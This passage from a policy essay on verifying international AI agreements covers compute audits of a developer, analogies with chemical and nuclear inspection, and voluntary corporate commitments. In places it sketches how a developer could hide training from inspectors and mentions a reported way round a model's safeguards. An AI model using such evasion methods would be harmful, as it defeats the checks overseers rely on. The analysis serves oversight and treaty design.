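The inspectors next account for the cluster's time. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year. The declared run took 139 million and, according to Larkfield's records, serving customers took another 277 million. That leaves 22 million, or 5 per cent, which Larkfield says went to repairs and idle time. At the cluster's usual efficiency, 22 million chip-hours could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Larkfield's explanation may be true, but the gap is too large to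 ignore, so the inspectors examine power and maintenance records for the hours in question.

The inspectors then check whether the declared run was what Larkfield said it was. They pick some of the intervals between fingerprints, rerun that part of the training and see whether the result matches. If Larkfield had misdescribed 5 per cent of the intervals, the inspectors would need to rerun 59 of them for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This would take a trusted data centre with 10,000 similar chips about 34 days. In a four-day visit it could rerun seven intervals, which gives a 30 per cent chance. The work would therefore have to continue after the inspectors left, in a facility that Larkfield trusted with its weights and training data, and no such facility exists yet.

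As a fallback, the agency could use a weaker check that Belfield describes. It would send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with undeclared work. The agency would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about any model running on it.

On the last day, the inspectors run an agreed set of safety tests inside Larkfield's protected hardware and take away the scores but no copy of the weights. They also interview several engineers in private, under a law that protects the engineers from being fired for answering. The home state and Larkfield may ask the agency to remove trade secrets, but not conclusions, from the draft report.

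The inspectors can report that the declared chips were present, the records were largely consistent and the model got certain scores. They cannot rule out that Larkfield rented chips in another country or copied the weights before the inspection. Unlike evaluators whom a developer admits voluntarily, they have a legal right to be there that the company cannot withdraw.

### Whether AI is harder to inspect than chemicals

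Finished AI models are much harder to inspect than chemicals, but this is mostly untrue of large training runs. People who doubt that an AI treaty could be verified often make the claim about software in general.

A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy in a few hours, hide anywhere and delete without leaving a physical trace. Chemical weapons are much harder to erase. OPCW inspectors found traces of a chemical warfare agent at a Syrian site in August 2025, after the government that ran the weapons programme had fallen. Chemists can also identify sarin from its molecular structure, whereas no similar test shows that a model is dangerous. A model might fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers asked in the wrong way.

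Large training runs are better suited to inspection than most chemical production. Only a few companies can afford the largest AI clusters, while the chemical industry is so widespread that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited plants in more than 80 countries. An agency could also count AI chips as they leave the factory. The ingredients for many chemical weapons are harder to track because they are ordinary industrial goods.

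Nuclear inspectors also face gaps like the one in Larkfield's chip-hours. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to extract about eight tonnes of plutonium a year from used nuclear fuel. A 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency deals with this by combining measurements with cameras, seals and frequent visits. AI inspectors could do the same, although they would have far less experience of which discrepancies are innocent.

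Chemical inspections are also harder than they look. Of 26 problems that the OPCW had identified in Syria's declarations since 2014, 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. In August 2025 Syrian experts told the organisation about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security concerns delayed the visit until late January. When the inspectors arrived, officials told them that the cylinders were gone and that they did not know where they were. The next day the authorities said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. This happened even though Syria's new government was generally cooperating.

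Technical progress could make AI development harder to inspect. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to spread one training run across many smaller sites. Ten hidden clusters of 5,000 chips each would together have as many chips as Larkfield. More efficient training would have a similar effect. An AI inspectorate would then face a problem that helped to defeat the biological protocol, because many small sites would be doing legitimate work and few outward signs would distinguish them from sites violating the treaty.

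## Binding companies without their state

The inspectors could enter Larkfield's data centre because the home state had joined a treaty. If it had refused, an international body could have tried to deal with Larkfield directly. For that to work, either international law would have to place duties on companies or Larkfield would have to accept oversight voluntarily.

### The UN Norms of 2003

In August 2003 a panel of human-rights experts, the UN Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, approved Norms for transnational corporations and other businesses. The Norms would have required a company, within its sphere of influence, to "promote, secure the fulfilment of, respect, ensure respect of and protect" human rights, which is close to what treaties require of governments. UN bodies would have monitored companies (paragraph 16), and companies would have owed reparation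 to the people they harmed (paragraph 18).

The panel's parent body, the Commission on Human Rights, stopped the project in April 2004. It said that it had not asked for the draft, that the draft had "no legal standing", and that the panel should not monitor compliance with it.

Business groups had lobbied hard against the Norms, but governments had their own reasons to resist. UN monitoring would have let an outside body supervise companies that governments considered theirs to regulate. Some developing countries also feared losing investment. Another worry was that negligent governments could pass their duties on to companies. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist whom the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2005 to find a way forward, shared that worry. He also rejected the claim that the Norms merely restated existing law.

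### The Guiding Principles and the treaty talks

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed Ruggie's alternative, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, without a vote in June 2011. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, while companies "should respect" human rights (Principle 11). A company should assess its effects on people, act on what it finds, track the results and report them (Principle 17). Larkfield should therefore examine whether its agents could harm hospital patients abroad, but the principles create no new obligations in international law, and no UN body can order it to do so. France made part of this approach binding on its largest companies in 2017, which again required a state willing to legislate.

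In June 2014 the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, for a proposal by Ecuador and South Africa to negotiate a binding treaty on companies. China, India and Russia voted in favour, while the United States, Japan and the EU members on the Council voted against. The resolution excluded purely local businesses, so critics objected that the treaty could cover a foreign clothing company but not the local factory next door. Since 2018 the drafts have mainly required states to regulate companies and give victims access to courts, so a process meant to bind companies has returned to national law. The negotiators had held eleven sessions by October 2025 without agreeing on a text.

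States could impose duties on companies, as they do on seabed contractors. In 2016 a UN-backed court, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, fined the company behind the newspaper *Al-Akhbar* €6,000 for contempt after the paper published details about confidential witnesses. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), five of the nine judges on Canada's Supreme Court let Eritrean miners pursue a claim that customary international law binds companies directly. The parties settled, so no court decided whether it does. Even if it does, such claims would concern abuses such as forced labour, and no customary rule yet specifies how a company should test a frontier model.

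### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 governments and developers signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security side by side. The Canadian prime minister's office published the list of signatories, which Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reproduced:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
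- **Other organisations:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to set up ways to interrupt the models' operation. The companies and governments also agreed to develop a common framework for evaluations covering cyberattacks, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks, and loss of control. A public repository would hold the results that are not sensitive. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

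The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of their countries was on the list of signatories. BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Several companies that signed are not frontier developers. Synthesia, for instance, makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. The Call remains open to new signatures.

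Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had already made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The French presidency therefore somewhat overstated the Paris Call's novelty when it presented the Call as the first declaration to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response. The Call does more than the Seoul commitments to connect developers with governments, but it includes fewer of the leading developers.

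The presidency's communiqué included no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026). A broken promise could still have legal consequences in some countries. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers about its practices. But American officials would then decide whether to hold OpenAI to a promise it had made in Paris.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

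Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded third-party evaluators, which could give outsiders closer access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment on 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

An evaluator who works inside a company can see much more than one who receives a finished model. The value of this access depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether they can see training runs in progress, and whether they can publish findings that the company dislikes. If the developer controls all three, the evaluators are not independent.

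On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as voluntary. Under it each company is to have four layers of control:

1. technical safeguards, including monitoring of models during training and measures to stop them from hacking into systems
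2. an internal team that checks whether those safeguards work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, though the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Two auditors could therefore approve very different safeguards. Google and Meta, which were missing from the Paris Call, did join the accord, plausibly because it came from their home government and gives foreign governments no part in the checks.

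### The argument from a willing company

These promises suggest a way around a reluctant home state. The argument runs as follows:

1. An overseer mainly needs access to models, records and staff, and the developer controls all of them.
2. The developer may grant this access without its government's permission.
3. Once the developer has promised access, it will keep its promise.
4. If the developer is willing, its home state's refusal to join a treaty is therefore irrelevant.

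The claim about access is largely right for ordinary safety tests, but some tests need information that only governments have. American law restricts knowledge of nuclear-weapon design, so a foreign evaluator may lack the secret information needed to judge whether a model has revealed too much. Intelligence agencies also know more than developers do about who is trying to steal their models' weights.

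A company can make its promise more reliable by signing a contract. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed a legally binding agreement on factory safety. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and independent engineers inspected over 1,600 factories. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2016 they did so against two brands. Both settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards factory repairs.

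Larkfield could sign a similar contract with an international evaluation body and agree to pay a large penalty if it refuses entry. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, generally enforce arbitration awards. Such a contract would be much stronger than the Paris Call because someone outside the company would have a right to sue.

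The Bangladeshi agreement also shows how such a contract can fail. Bangladesh's courts ordered the inspectors' office to close, and after a long dispute, a local body that included factory owners took over the inspections in 2020. The engineers worked in Bangladesh and needed its permission, even though the brands had not withdrawn their consent. Larkfield's home state would have the same power over evaluators on its territory. If it banned their visits, Larkfield could argue that performing the contract had become illegal. A court may also refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy (Article V(2)(b) of the New York Convention).

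### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

A developer can act without permission only until its government decides otherwise. Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute examine the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before launching it in June 2026. Within days of the launch, the US government restricted who could use the model.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reported that any foreign national would need an export licence from the Commerce Department to use either one. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable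 both models for all customers to ensure that it complied. According to Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (2026), the company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond.

Anthropic obeyed the order but thought it was a mistake. As the company understood it, officials were worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company replied that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), it warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

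The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Only selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the government, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but objected to making such oversight permanent.

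National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Under the "deemed exports" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. A similar order would therefore restrict access for both a British tester in London and a Canadian evaluator embedded in a San Francisco office. The company could be unable to give them access lawfully even if it had promised to.

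The directive was arguably about customers, not evaluators, and a sensible government might well give evaluators licences. But the evaluators would then be working with the home state's permission, which the argument from a willing company was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute

The United States soon restricted evaluators as well. The British institute, founded in 2023, tests models before release through voluntary arrangements with developers. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access, the first time it had excluded the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra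 before its release.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and justified the policy partly by saying "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* said that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not publicly give its reasons for the decision on Mythos 5.1, so it is not certain that the request explains it.

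Most accounts describe a request, although Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing. If it was only a request, the companies could lawfully have refused, but refusing would have been risky three months after the directive on Fable 5.

The administration reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked how long the new arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems justified, since Britain lost access even though it is a close ally with an unusually well-funded institute. It needed diplomacy with Washington to recover access that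 the companies had once given it directly, and Barbados would have much less to bargain with.

Voluntary testing is still useful despite this episode. The British testers have examined some of the most capable models before release without a treaty, and it would be foolish to give that up while waiting for one. But the Paris Call would not have prevented the interruption, because a developer could keep its reported promise of evaluation by "qualified" independent experts while admitting only American ones.

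### Secrecy and military contracts

The home state can have good reasons to restrict access. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Every additional group with access to unreleased models gives spies another target. Testing inside protected hardware reduces that risk but does not remove it.

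Military work is another obstacle. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An evaluator without an American security clearance cannot see classified work. The company could also lose its own clearance, because American rules require it to deal with any foreign interest that has the power to influence its management in ways that could affect classified contracts. A contract that let an international body pause Larkfield's training run could plausibly give that body such power, though one that only let evaluators test public models probably would not.

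A government that buys from a developer can also punish it. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge paused the designation in one case, but an appeals court refused to do so in the other, according to News Anyway. A developer can therefore resist its home state in court and sometimes win. Resisting on behalf of a foreign inspectorate would be harder, since American courts usually defer to the government on national security.

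### Refusal, relocation and Chinese developers

Voluntary oversight does not bind a company that declines it. Companies that agree take on the burden of testing and disclosure, so a less careful competitor may gain from staying out. Customers can reduce this advantage. In 2010, 58 private security companies signed an international code of conduct, and Switzerland later required security companies that work abroad from its territory to join. Governments that buy AI services could likewise accept only developers that admit independent evaluators, much as Mottley wants the terms of sale to include a power to end the service. This would work best for large buyers, and it would not affect a model that a company keeps for its own use.

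A company willing to accept international oversight might try to escape its home state by moving. Larkfield could incorporate in a country that welcomed such oversight. But sending its model weights there could require an export licence, its engineers might not want to go, and the new country would need enough chips and electricity. The home state would have plenty of time to object. Avoiding oversight is easier, because a company can keep its weights where they are and refuse to sign.

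Chinese developers have less room to make promises separately from their state. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an international AI inspectorate would count as such a body, so a cautious company would seek approval first. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to support state intelligence work. State-linked investors hold small stakes with special rights in some technology businesses, including an Alibaba subsidiary.

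In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments on testing and transparency through a Chinese industry alliance. An international body could compare those commitments with the White House Accord and look for common ground. It would probably need Beijing's approval to do so, and after June 2026, American developers may be under a similar constraint.

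### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a foreign institute can generally test the model without the consent of the company or its home state. In 2025 an American government institute downloaded DeepSeek's models and evaluated them on its own servers. But such tests happen too late for a bad result to prevent the model's release.

Publishing a model's weights also makes some promises impossible to keep. Mistral joined the Paris Call's commitment to set up ways of interrupting its models, but it publishes the weights of many of them and can shut down only the copies on its own servers. An overseer would therefore have to persuade the developer to delay publication until the tests were finished.

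Home states face the same limit. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the Fable 5 controls with the American restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once the technology was freely available around the world. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, and frontier models need far more hardware than an encryption program. But if open models keep catching up, governments will find it harder to use access to closed models as leverage.

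### The advantage of dealing with a few firms

One argument for approaching developers directly is that there are so few of them. A treaty that covered every country would need more than 190 ratifications, whereas Macron brought several of the most important developers into one meeting. If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a voluntary promise for a year, the chance that all of them keep it is 59 per cent (0.9⁵) for five companies, but about half of 1 per cent (0.9⁵⁰) for 50.

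The argument is weaker because the companies do not decide independently. If one abandons expensive testing and releases its models sooner, the others will be tempted to follow. But five companies can watch one another more easily than 50 can, and each may keep its promises as long as it sees the others keeping theirs. Direct talks are therefore worth having, especially on shared test methods and quick warnings, where companies gain from cooperating and governments have less reason to interfere.

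The small number of frontier companies also makes them easy for their home states to control. A single letter from the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models offline everywhere. An international body that relied on the companies' promises would need those promises to hold even if a home state sent a similar letter.
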